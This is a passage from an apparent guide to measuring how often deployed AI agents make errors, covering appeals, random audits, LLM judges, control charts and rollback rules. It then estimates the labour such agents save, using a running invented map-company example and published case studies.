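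| | Refused | Appealed | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who met the rules | 75 | 15 | 12 |
| Sellers who did not | 225 | 12 | 1 |
| All refused sellers | 300 | 27 | 13 |

The marketplace can't get a usable error rate from overturned refusals alone. Only 13 refusals were overturned, or 4.3% of all refusals, although 25% of all refusals were wrong. Dividing the 13 by the number of appeals instead gives 48%, which is far too high because wrongly refused sellers were more likely to appeal.

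The number of false rejections that appeals correct is *F* × *a* × *d*, where *F* is the number of false rejections, *a* is the share of wrongly refused sellers who appeal, and *d* is the share of their appeals that reviewers decide correctly. Here it is 75 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 12. The marketplace can estimate *d* by giving reviewers cases with known answers. It can't learn *a* from appeals, because it doesn't know which of the sellers who didn't appeal met the rules. It has to check a random sample of all refusals to estimate *F*.

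Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the marketplace moved its appeal form to a less visible page and half as many sellers appealed, reinstatements would fall by about half even if the agent had not improved. The platform-to-business regulation requires platforms to publish yearly complaint numbers and outcomes, but those figures also depend on how many sellers complain.

A reviewer may overturn a refusal even when the agent made no mistake. The seller may have sent a document that did not exist when the agent refused, or the reviewer may have accepted a forged invoice. Reviewers should therefore record why they reversed each decision and distinguish misread evidence from new evidence.

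Appeals also reveal almost nothing about false approvals, because a fraudster has no reason to contest being accepted. If a company judged its agent only by how many decisions were overturned on appeal, an agent that approved everyone would get a perfect score.

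## Tracking errors after launch

The map company in the invented example auto-clears 7,000 of its 10,000 checks a month. To learn how many of those decisions are wrong, it has to go back and check some of them. (All its figures below are invented too.)

### Auditing the cases nobody saw

Complaints, like appeals, reveal only some of the errors. Pinterest measures how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that these measurements correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. A baker whose open shop is marked closed on a map will probably complain, but hardly anyone will report a wrong suite number.

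Escalated cases are misleading for a different reason, because the software picked them as the ones the agent was more likely to get wrong. The agent is wrong on 10% of them, and applying that rate to the 7,000 auto-cleared cases would predict 700 errors when there are actually 70. Escalated cases also may not show that the agent is getting worse. If a popular directory starts publishing wrong opening hours and the agent trusts it, the agent will be confident in its wrong answers, so those cases won't be escalated and the escalated ones will look the same as before.

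In a random audit sample, every auto-cleared case has the same chance of selection, regardless of how confident the agent was or whether anyone complained. Suppose the company rechecks 300 of the 7,000 auto-cleared cases and finds 3 wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, or 70 errors, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.34% to 2.9%, or about 24 to 203 errors. Adding the 60 errors that reviewers miss in escalated cases brings the total to about 130, a residual error rate of 1.3%.

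More audits narrow the interval. If the company finds the same rate every month for a year, it will have 36 errors in 3,600 audited cases and an interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. However, a yearly figure can hide a month with an unusually high error rate.

As in the tests before launch, the auditor should use better evidence than the agent had, such as a phone call, judge each case before seeing the agent's decision, and include the cases she can't settle in the total. If she confirmed 3 errors among the 300 cases and couldn't settle 10 others, the number of errors would be between 3 and 13, or 1% to 4.3%.

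Many teams rely on people to check their agents, but checking a random share of the confident cases seems less common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey and interviews, conducted between April and November 2025, with teams that build agents. Of the 31 teams with deployed agents that answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people checking outputs and 52% used a model as a judge. Some of the interviewed teams, including one whose agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, send low-confidence outputs to experts and also have people check a random share of the confident ones. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with known answers. The researchers reached many survey respondents through their own networks, so the survey percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

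### Sampling some cases more heavily

A plain random sample contains few cases of any rare type, even if errors in that type are especially serious. Suppose 700 of the 7,000 auto-cleared decisions mark a business as closed. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of these. The company can instead check 150 closures and 150 other decisions, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the 7,000 to estimate the overall rate.

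| | Auto-cleared | Audited | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures | 700 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 28 |
| Other decisions | 6,300 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 42 |
| Total | 7,000 | 300 | 7 | 1.0% | 70 |

Each audited closure represents 4.67 decisions (700 ÷ 150), and each other audited decision represents 42. Without these weights, 7 errors in 300 would give an error rate of 2.3%, more than twice the correct estimate. The weighted total is nearly as precise as one from a plain random sample, and the company learns much more about closures. Its software had estimated a 1% chance of error for all 7,000 cases, but the interval for closures runs from 1.8% to 8.5%, entirely above the 1.4% cut-off for human review, so closures should go to a person.

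Pinterest gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its number of views times a risk score from the company's safety software, then corrects for those chances in the estimate. Over a year, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Even posts without a risk score keep some chance of selection, so that the audit can find violations the safety software missed. Weighting too heavily by risk can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged, because a few unlikely selections then had too much influence on the estimate.

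Government auditors used weighted samples to examine software that grants benefits to survivors of US military veterans. The software follows fixed rules and is not a language model, but it can approve a claim without an employee seeing it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors suspected that claims involving high blood pressure were riskier, so they checked 80 of those and 80 others.

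Reviewers found nine decisions that led to wrong payments, from which they estimated a total of 418, with a 90% interval of 124 to 713. The published totals imply that five of the nine involved high blood pressure and represented about 12 decisions each, while the other four represented about 89 each. Error rates were therefore similar in the two groups, at about 6% for high blood pressure and 5% for the rest, and a simple random sample of 160 would have given a narrower interval. The review's best estimate of the error rate is about 5%, and its headline figure of "at least 2 percent" is the lower limit.

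The auditors also found that none of the 160 decisions met the requirements for listing the evidence used, an error that had persisted through years of quality checks. An analyst had reported it in April 2020, a month before the agency began phasing in the software, but officials closed the report without a fix because they thought the notices to claimants were sufficient. The agency later checked automated decisions against a list that covered whether the software had read the data correctly and reached the right outcome, but left out much of what the law requires in a notice. The auditors found similar errors in 20 decisions from autumn 2025. The agency maintains that its automated decisions are lawful, and the evidence did support most of the approvals. But an audit can only measure the kinds of error on its checklist, so the map company's auditors should check the agent's work against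 everything they would expect of a person's.

### Adding a second model's judgments

A second model can reread all 7,000 auto-cleared files for much less than people could. But because errors are rare, false alarms can badly inflate its error count. If 1% of decisions are wrong, and the model catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of correct decisions, it will flag 2.8% of all cases, nearly three times the true error rate.

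Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many machine judgments with a few human ones. The company measures how far the judge's error rate is from the human one on the audited cases, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the rest:

error rate = J − (j − h).

J is the share of unaudited cases the judge flags, j is the share of audited cases it flags, and h is the share of audited cases that people found to be wrong.

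After a year, the map company has 3,600 audited cases, 36 of them wrong (h = 1.00%), and 80,400 unaudited ones. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 36 errors and 6 correct decisions in the audit (j = 0.83%), and 724 of the unaudited cases (J = 0.90%). The estimate is 0.90 − (0.83 − 1.00), or 1.07%. Its 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(D ÷ n + V ÷ N),

where n and N are the numbers of audited and unaudited cases, D is the variance of the difference between the judge's answer and the person's (each recorded as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right"), and V is the variance of the judge's answers. This gives ±0.24 percentage points, compared with ±0.33 from the human checks alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 3,000 more human checks.

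The judge helps here because it disagreed with people on only 18 audited cases, half the number of errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of correct decisions would disagree with people on about 78 cases, and the interval would be about 50% wider than with no judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying J and j by a weight that depends on how good the judge is. With a weight of zero, the judge has no effect. For the judge with 2% false alarms, the best weight is about 0.27, which makes the interval about a tenth narrower than with human checks alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the judge is biased.

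The company needs new human checks whenever it changes the agent's model, because an LLM judge can be good at spotting one model's mistakes and bad at spotting another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 when judging those from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the more accurate one look clearly worse.

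### Watching for changes

Monthly audits are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. At a 1% error rate, an audit of 300 cases will find nine or more errors less than once in 250 months, so nine is a reasonable alarm level. But if the error rate tripled to 3%, the audit would find nine or more errors only about 54% of the time. Pinterest, whose model labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, can detect a week-to-week relative change of 5% to 6.5%. A company with a smaller audit also needs faster signals, even if they are less direct.

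One way to track errors after launch is to have the agent run a fixed set of test cases every day, using saved copies of the web pages. This can reveal a change the model's provider hasn't announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. It concludes that undisclosed changes were widespread, though most were inferred from shifts in the models' word probabilities.

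The test set should include borderline cases, because small changes affect those first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model gives two next words almost equal probability, so even a tiny change to the model can alter its answer. A café with evenly balanced evidence might be similarly sensitive. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of test cases whose outcome changes between versions, for instance from a decision to an escalation. This measure would miss an agent that still updates a record but now enters the wrong phone number, so the company should score the content too.

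Tests on saved pages can't detect changes in the live evidence, so the company also needs to track the agent's real work. A *control chart* helps distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. The company plots a figure every day, such as the number of escalations, and investigates when it is more than three standard deviations above or below its average. With about 333 checks a day and 30% of them escalated, the average is 100 escalations and the standard deviation is about 8, so the limits are roughly 75 and 125. A rise could mean that a website has started blocking the agent. A fall can be more serious, because the agent may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

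If nothing has changed, a chart like this gives a false alarm about once in 370 days, according to the calculation in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025). A company with 20 such charts should expect one about every 18 days. Caseloads also vary by weekday and season, so setting the limits from past variation is safer than relying on the formula alone.

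A small but lasting shift can stay inside the limits for weeks. A *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the daily deviations instead of judging each day separately. For escalations, the company could calculate

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 104),

where xₜ is the day's number of escalations, and investigate when S passes 42. If the average rises from 100 to 108, S grows by about 4 a day and sets off the alarm after about ten days. The ordinary chart would take about six weeks on average. A second sum can track falls in the same way. When *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both kinds of chart to escalator breakdowns and repairs, the CUSUM had passed a strict alarm level by the 16th observation, while the ordinary chart never detected the change.

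The company should also break down its figures by region, language and type of business. Suppose 2% of auto-cleared cases, or 140, involve websites in Portuguese, and the agent gets a third of them wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 1.6%, well within the audit's margin of error. The 300 audited cases include only about six in Portuguese. To find such problems, the company has to sample small groups more heavily or combine several months of audits.

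A separate chart of how often a tool makes each decision can help reveal errors. In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience, who needed only a four-week online course. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, citing NBC News, reports that the tool also picked recruits with no such experience. Certain keywords in a résumé were enough for the tool to pick someone, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. ICE later reviewed résumés by hand and reassigned the affected recruits for more training, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). A chart might have shown a jump in the share of recruits that the tool classed as experienced. A small audit could also have caught the error. If half of the recruits classed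 as experienced had no police experience, a random sample of ten would have missed the error only about once in a thousand tries.

Finally, the company can track where the agent's evidence comes from and how old it is. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a legal agent that starts citing invalid cases after a faulty update fills its database with old law. The paper recommends an immediate alert when a large share of the evidence, such as 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

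### Slowing, stopping and rolling back

The company can plan for changes it makes itself, so it reruns the full test set before changing the model, the prompt or a data source, and recalibrates the agent's confidence scores afterwards. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends setting a separate limit for each category of risk in advance, so that better results on phone numbers can't hide worse results on closures. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter and requires a company to suspend an agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. If the provider lets customers stay on the old version, the company can keep using it while testing the new one.

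Unexpected problems need a rule too, written before anyone is under pressure to keep the agent running. The map company's rule might look like this:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A daily figure goes outside its limits | Rerun the affected cases and check 20 by hand the same day |
| A monthly audit finds nine or more errors | Slow down: lower the risk cut-off so that more cases go to people |
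| The whole interval for one type of case is above 1.4% | Stop auto-clearing that type |
| The daily test score drops below its limit after an update | Roll back to the last version that passed |

Stopping automatic clearance for one type of case is much more practical than stopping it for all of them. Sending all 7,000 auto-cleared cases to reviewers would add 194 hours of work a month to the existing 83, even at 100 seconds each. Each case will take longer if the company can't trust the agent's research. During a full stop, the company may have to leave less urgent records unchanged until somebody can check them.

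A rollback works only if an earlier version is still available. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflow. Rolling back the model won't help if a bad data source caused the errors, and it doesn't correct decisions the company has already published. The company therefore needs to record the model, prompt and sources behind each decision, so it can find and recheck everything the agent decided after the problem began.

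### Errors that surface months later

The company sometimes learns that a decision was wrong only long afterwards. For example, the agent might reject a report in March that a shop has closed, and a street photograph might show the shop empty in September. The developers of the insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study have a similar problem, because they learn of mistakes only from later financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

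The shop may have closed in June, so the September photograph doesn't prove that the March decision was wrong. An auditor has to estimate the closing date, perhaps from a farewell post or the last customer review. If the shop had already closed by March, the company counts the error in its March statistics.

Some errors are discovered late, so recent months look better than they were. Suppose the company learned of 20 errors in its March decisions within a month, and the total has since grown to 50. For its September decisions, it learned of 25 errors within a month. The agent seems to have improved if the company compares 50 with 25, but the one-month count is a quarter higher for September than for March. The company should compare months only after the same amount of time has passed since each, and only if it looked equally hard for errors in both. Errors discovered late are also worth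 adding to the test set, because the first checks missed them.

### When the agent's answers come back as evidence

Publishing an error can increase the agent's confidence in it, because directories copy the map and the copied entries look like confirmation. The agent may then auto-clear a record it would have escalated before. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that errors may build up when predictions are used to make further predictions.

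To break this loop, the company needs to log what it published and when. If a directory started showing a café's old opening hours only after the map did, the agent shouldn't count the directory as independent evidence.

A similar loop can develop in a voting system like Foursquare's, which judges contributors' accuracy by its own decisions. In the invented café vote, the probability that the café had closed was 74%, largely because the volunteer wrongly reported open places as closed only 2% of the time. Suppose the system had decided other votes against him when he was right. The software counts those reports as mistakes and raises its estimate of his false-report rate to 6%. The same three votes now give a probability of 49%, so the closed café stays on the map and the software records another mistake against him.

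The same thing can happen to an agent's confidence scores if the company recalibrates them using auto-cleared decisions that nobody checked. The recalibration would count every such decision as correct, which would make the agent appear to need even less review. The company should therefore grade both contributors and agents only on cases where a phone call, a visit or another outside source has established the answer.

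## Measuring the labour saved

An agent that closes 70% of a company's cases does not necessarily save 70% of its reviewers' time. *Labour saved* is the number of human hours the work took before, minus all the human hours it takes afterwards, for the same cases at the same or better quality:

labour saved = (N × t₀ + E₀ × w) − (N × q × t₁ + E₁ × w + A + U).

N is the number of cases, and t₀ is the average handling time per case when people do everything. After the change, a share q of the cases still goes to a person, who spends an average of t₁ on each. E₀ and E₁ are the numbers of wrong decisions before and after the change, and w is the time it takes to correct one. A is the time people spend on audits, and U is the time they spend on upkeep, such as rerunning tests and correcting the agent's instructions.

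Companies seldom publish most of these quantities. The automation rate gives only q, and the cases left for people tend to be the slow ones. The formula omits the agent's speed because an agent that takes ten minutes uses no labour if nobody is waiting for it. It also omits reviewer satisfaction, since a reviewer can find an agent helpful and still spend nearly as long on each case as without it.

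Some companies measure the labour saved by counting the tickets their staff no longer handle. Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, uses language models to work out refunds when part of a food order is missing. It reports "roughly 32,000 fewer manual tickets per month". The hours saved depend on how long each ticket takes, and would be 267 a month at 30 seconds a ticket or 2,667 at five minutes. The saving also depends on the baseline. When Grab first let customers report partly missing items, it sent every such report to its support staff, so a comparison with that period would count tickets that the new option had created.

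### Kuaishou's 1,900 hours

Ruan and colleagues report "over 1,900 equivalent annotation hours saved" at Kuaishou, and their other figures are consistent with this total. MAPS, the agent that updates place records from street photographs, takes an average of 20.8 seconds per image, compared with 90 seconds for manual annotation, a saving of 69.2 seconds, or 76.9%. Kuaishou had processed more than 100,000 images, and the saving on 100,000 comes to 1,922 hours.

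This calculation subtracts machine time from human time. In the paper's tests, the 20.8 seconds cover the time from the image to the agent's recommendation and exclude any human review. Kuaishou sends uncertain cases to reviewers, but neither the paper nor its appendices report what share of cases they review or how long they spend on them.

The true saving could therefore be higher or lower. If no image needed a person, Kuaishou would save the full 90 seconds per image, or 2,500 hours in total. If reviewers spent 90 seconds on each image they saw, the saving would be 2,250 hours if 10% of images went to review and 1,250 hours if 50% did. On that assumption, the published figure would be right only if about 23% of images went to review, because 23% of 90 seconds is about 20.8 seconds. The test photographs showed an average of 1.6 businesses each, and one uncertain business could be enough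 to send an image to a reviewer.

The agent's output also has to be comparable to a human's. In the test on 197 photographs, MAPS produced 83.9% of the useful recommendations that human reviewers considered possible. Matching a careful annotator's work would take extra human time to find the rest and correct the agent's mistakes.

Kuaishou extrapolates its figure to hundreds of thousands of hours saved across its collection of tens of millions of images. This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have annotated the whole collection. The agent saves no labour on an image that nobody was going to look at, although the updated record may still be valuable.

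### Timing the reviewers

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, timed its fraud investigators rather than its software. The investigators check orders, accounts and network addresses to decide whether a suspicious case is malicious. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes an analysis of each case for them. JD.com randomly sent 80% of live requests to SHERLOCK and 20% to an older system, which produced a standard text from the factors that its fraud models weighted most heavily.

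| | Older system | SHERLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 15.24 minutes | 3.13 minutes |
| Time within which reviewers finished 95% of cases | 45.10 minutes | 8.50 minutes |
| Share of analyses that experts accepted | 31% | 82% |
| Cases per day | 945 | 4,600 |

This design is much better than Kuaishou's because both averages measure human time and the random split makes it unlikely that SHERLOCK got the easier cases. However, the 79.5% cut is relative to reviewers using the older software, so it doesn't show how SHERLOCK compares with unaided work.

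The rise in daily cases from 945 to 4,600 adds no evidence beyond the drop in time per case from 15.24 to 3.13 minutes, because cases multiplied by time comes to 240 hours a day both before and after. The figures also describe more output from the same staff, so JD.com would save hours only if it had a fixed number of cases to review.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert who trusts a well-written analysis and stops checking it will accept more analyses and finish sooner. In a separate test on 1,000 cases labelled by 15 senior experts, SHERLOCK's best version caught slightly more of the malicious cases than the older system (84% against 82%) but wrongly flagged more of the innocent ones (10% against 4%). The saving is real if reviewers catch those extra false alarms within their three minutes, but if they accept them, JD.com is working faster partly by making worse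 decisions. Lu and colleagues don't report an error rate for the reviewers' final decisions, which would show whether this is happening.

The time per case also leaves out the work of building and maintaining the system. The senior experts helped build a knowledge base of 1,850 entries and corrected the examples JD.com used for training. During 90 days of use, the acceptance rate fell twice as fraudsters changed tactics, and it recovered only after JD.com retrained the model on new expert corrections.

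A second JD.com system helps staff decide whether product reviews are fake. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, report that it cut the average time for a manual check by 75% in a live comparison. They don't give the number of cases or the minutes per check, so the percentage can't be turned into hours. They also don't say how JD.com assigned cases to the two groups. The system caught 27% more fake reviews. If the number of manual checks grew by the same proportion, total checking time fell by about 68%, because 1.27 × 0.25 is about 0.32.

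The evidence on quality is better than for SHERLOCK. Precision in manual checks rose by 2.2%. The researchers counted 96.4% of the analyses as "adopted", meaning that staff could use them because the verdict was accurate and the evidence persuasive.

Stripe's 26% is a cut in the *median* handling time, which is the time taken by the middle case when cases are sorted by length. Medians can't be added up to give total hours. In this invented example, five compliance reviews take between 10 minutes and two hours without an agent.

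| | Minutes for each review | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | 10, 15, 20, 60, 120 | 20 | 225 |
| Agent speeds up the short reviews | 8, 11, 15, 60, 120 | 15 | 214 |
| Agent speeds up the long reviews | 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 | 20 | 135 |

The first agent cuts the median by 25% but total hours by only 5%, while the second cuts total hours by 40% and leaves the median unchanged. Stripe's saving in total hours could therefore be much smaller or larger than 26%. Phillippi and Cui don't give the mean, the total hours or a comparison group. They describe the 26% as early progress, and a larger saving may be possible given the time analysts used to spend collecting documents.

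### Skipping checks without saving much time

Marques and colleagues examined about 7,000 checks of individual fields, such as an invoice number, in 200 applications to a Portuguese programme that refunds home energy improvements. Reviewers could have skipped 76% of the checks, but in live use their productivity rose by only 20.1%. If productivity means applications per hour, each application took 16.7% less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.201), though the paper also describes the change as a cut in time of over 20%.

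Part of the gap probably arises because the 76% covers only some of the reviewers' checklist. The sample had about 35 field checks per application, while the checklist has more than 80 items. If the two counts are comparable, the software settled about 27 of those items. They were probably quick to check by hand, since a person can compare the tax number on a form with the one on an invoice in a few seconds. Reviewers still had to resolve discrepancies and write to applicants about twice per application on average. The software also didn't support the formats of about 10% of documents.

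Some reviewers also lost confidence in the tool after seeing mistakes, even though most were minor or false alerts. Losing confidence can reduce the savings, because a reviewer who repeats a check the tool has already done saves no time on it.

The software processed about 80,000 applications in less than three weeks. The evaluation as a whole became more than two months shorter, but its length still depended on how fast people worked.

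Some experienced reviewers estimated that the tool saved them up to 40% of their time, about twice the measured gain. The measured gain is itself uncertain because it comes from comparing the periods before and after the tool arrived, and reviewers may have become faster with practice or the later applications may have been easier. The share of applicants who appealed also fell, from 25.8% to 20.4%. If the tool caused that drop, it saved time on appeals that the measured time per application may not include. The programme used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might settle more of the checklist.

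### Work saved over sampling

Medical researchers have been measuring savings from automated screening for 20 years. To write a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, they may have to read thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant. Software can reduce the reading by discarding some abstracts unread. Discarding abstracts at random also reduces the reading, but halving it this way loses about half of the relevant studies.

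*Work saved over sampling* subtracts what random discarding would achieve:

work saved over sampling = share skipped − (1 − recall).

Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure called work saved over sampling in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006). It is the share of all studies that reviewers can skip, minus the share of relevant studies that are lost. Discarding studies at random scores zero because the two shares are equal. Cohen and colleagues fixed recall, the share of relevant studies that the software keeps, at 95%. Their software reduced the reading for 11 of 15 reviews of drugs, and by half or more for three of them.

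*Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes using an algorithm to choose which abstracts the second of two readers could skip. Normally, both read every abstract. In a review of infections around birth, the second reader skipped 4,953 of 9,648 abstracts, or 51.3%, and the team still found 66 of the 68 eligible studies. Subtracting the 2.9% of eligible studies missed from the 51.3% gives a work saved over sampling of 48.4%. At a minute per abstract, the second reader saved about 83 hours. The first reader still read everything, so the team's total reading fell by only 26%.

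The subtraction matters most when a tool discards nearly everything. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test in which language models screened about 4,500 abstracts, 172 of them relevant. Their counts give the following results for three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstracts skipped | Relevant studies lost | Work saved over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
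| Gemma 7B | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama3-Athene 70B | 95.4% | 97.1% | 72.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8% | 91.9% | 52.3% | 39.6% |

The most accurate model was useless because it rejected every abstract. None of these models would be acceptable for a real review, but ranking them by work saved reverses their order by accuracy and by automation rate. Madeyski and colleagues looked at 29 papers on screening with language models. Five of the papers claimed to save work, but none of those five accounted for the consequences of missed studies. Madeyski and colleagues also recommend counting any abstract a model fails to classify as one a person must read, instead of leaving it out of the figures.

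For the map company in the invented example, the "relevant" cases are those where the agent is wrong. The software skips human review for 70% of cases and escalates 300 of the agent's 370 errors, so recall is 81% and the work saved over sampling is 70% − 19%, or 51%. This score measures how much better the software chooses cases than random selection would. The formula assumes that all cases take equally long to review, so the score isn't the percentage of hours saved. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) points out the same drawback for documents of different lengths.

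The formula also gives a one-point loss of recall the same weight as one point of skipped reading, which suits few real tasks. Madeyski and colleagues suggest weighting a missed study ten times as heavily as a false positive unless the people using the review choose another ratio.

Some papers instead report *specificity*, the share of irrelevant documents that the software correctly discards. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) notes that specificity is equivalent to normalised work saved over sampling. The equivalence holds only when the tools being compared have the same recall. Gemma's specificity was 100%.

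### How fast people think they are

Asking reviewers how much time they save is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks.

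Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

The slowdown is out of date because the programmers used tools from early 2025, but their mistaken impression is still relevant to verification work. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary instead of searching for documents may find the work less tiring and assume it was also quicker.

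METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part the first time now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these results as unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger.

Some programmers refused to take part in the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did work of a different quality with AI, for instance writing more tests or documentation. Time records also became unreliable when people worked on something else while an agent was running.

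In a survey published three months later, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because value isn't the same as speed. However, METR suspects that the highest estimates are too high.

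### The map company's hours

The map company in the running example now has all the figures it needs for the labour formula, though the figures are invented. Before it had an agent, people did 10,000 checks a month, spent an average of 90 seconds on each, and got 200 wrong. Correcting an error takes ten minutes, whether a person or the agent made it.

| Human hours per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
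| Checking or reviewing cases | 250.0 (10,000 × 90 seconds) | 83.3 (3,000 × 100 seconds) |
| Auditing auto-cleared cases | 0 | 7.5 (300 × 90 seconds) |
| Rework | 33.3 (200 errors) | 21.7 (130 errors) |
| Upkeep of the agent | 0 | 20.0 |
| Total | 283.3 | 132.5 |

The company saves 150.8 hours a month, or 53%, although its automation rate is 70%. It also meets the quality condition, since the residual error rate falls from 2% to 1.3%.

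Suppose the agent closes the quick cases. The 7,000 checks it clears used to take 60 seconds each and the other 3,000 took 160, so the average is still 90 seconds. Closing 70% of the cases then removes only 117 of the 250 hours of checking, or 47%. The agent's research saves another 50 hours by cutting the harder cases from 160 seconds to 100. Audits and upkeep add 27.5 hours of work, and fewer errors save 11.7 hours.

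The result depends heavily on how long people spend on escalated cases. If each took 200 seconds instead of 100, the saving would drop from 53% to 24%. At about 281 seconds, it would disappear, even though the automation rate would still be 70%. The time allowed for auditing is also optimistic, because 90 seconds is very little for an auditor who has to phone the café. Allowing five minutes per audited case would reduce the saving from 53% to 47%.

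The company could save more hours by reviewing less. The next table assumes the same hours for audits and upkeep in every row.

| Cases escalated | Errors left | Human hours | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 89.2 | 69% |
| The 1,000 riskiest | 210 | 90.3 | 68% |
| The 3,000 riskiest | 130 | 132.5 | 53% |
| All | 74 | 317.6 | −12% |

Reviewing the 1,000 riskiest cases adds almost no net hours, because the reviews take about as long as the rework they prevent. Reviewing the next 2,000 takes a net 42 hours and prevents 80 errors, or about half an hour per error. The company has chosen to use some of the labour it saved to raise quality above its previous level.

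The first row doesn't count as labour saved in the full sense, though its percentage is the highest, because the agent alone would leave 370 errors, nearly twice as many as the manual process did. Rework hours measure the company's time but not the trouble for a café owner whose customers think she has closed, so quality has to be a separate condition.

### Running a fair trial

The map company could replace these assumptions with measurements by running a trial. Before anyone opens a new case, software would randomly assign it to either the manual process or the agent and its reviewers. Time spent on the case would count toward its assigned group, even if a reviewer gives up on a difficult manual check and asks the agent for help. Unfinished cases would also stay in their assigned groups. METR's programmers held back tasks they would rather do with AI, but the company's reviewers couldn't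 do this with their cases because they don't usually choose them.

The same people can work in both groups, which prevents one fast reviewer from distorting the result. However, they may learn from the agent's files which websites to try first and then do the manual checks faster. Separate teams avoid this, but the company should have them swap groups halfway through so that differences between the teams cancel out.

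The company has to log all the human hours in both groups, including audits, rework, complaints, appeals and meetings about the agent. Dividing the total hours by the number of cases finished is safer than timing each case, because a reviewer may have several open at once. Comparing the logged hours with the paid hours will show whether any work is missing from the log. Correcting the agent's instructions takes as long for 5,000 cases as for 10,000, so a trial on half the caseload would double the upkeep time per case unless the company divides that time by the full caseload.

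Auditors who don't know which group a case came from should then check a random sample from each. Handling time is easy to compare, and a few hundred cases per group would establish a difference of a minute. Error rates take far more. With separate groups, the number of audited cases needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 × e(1 − e) ÷ m²,

where e is the error rate and m is the largest increase in errors that the company would tolerate. For a 2% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 3,070. A shadow run usually needs fewer audits, because the agent and the checkers decide the same cases. The company can therefore establish in the shadow run that quality is good enough and use the trial's audits to make sure that it hasn't collapsed in live use.

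The trial should last at least three months. Reviewers are slow while they learn a new tool, and they may check its work unusually carefully at first. They later get faster, either because they know where to look or because they have stopped checking. The company can use seeded errors to distinguish the two, since the catch rate falls only in the second case. Three months would also have covered both drops in SHERLOCK's acceptance rate. The company should report the results week by week and keep the training period separate, because an average over the whole trial could hide a saving that was still growing or already shrinking.

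After the trial, the company can keep sending a random 2% of cases to the manual process. That is 200 checks a month, or about five hours of work. These checks keep the baseline up to date when the mix of cases changes, and they can also serve as the unaided checks that keep reviewers in practice.

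## Working out the cost and deciding on staffing

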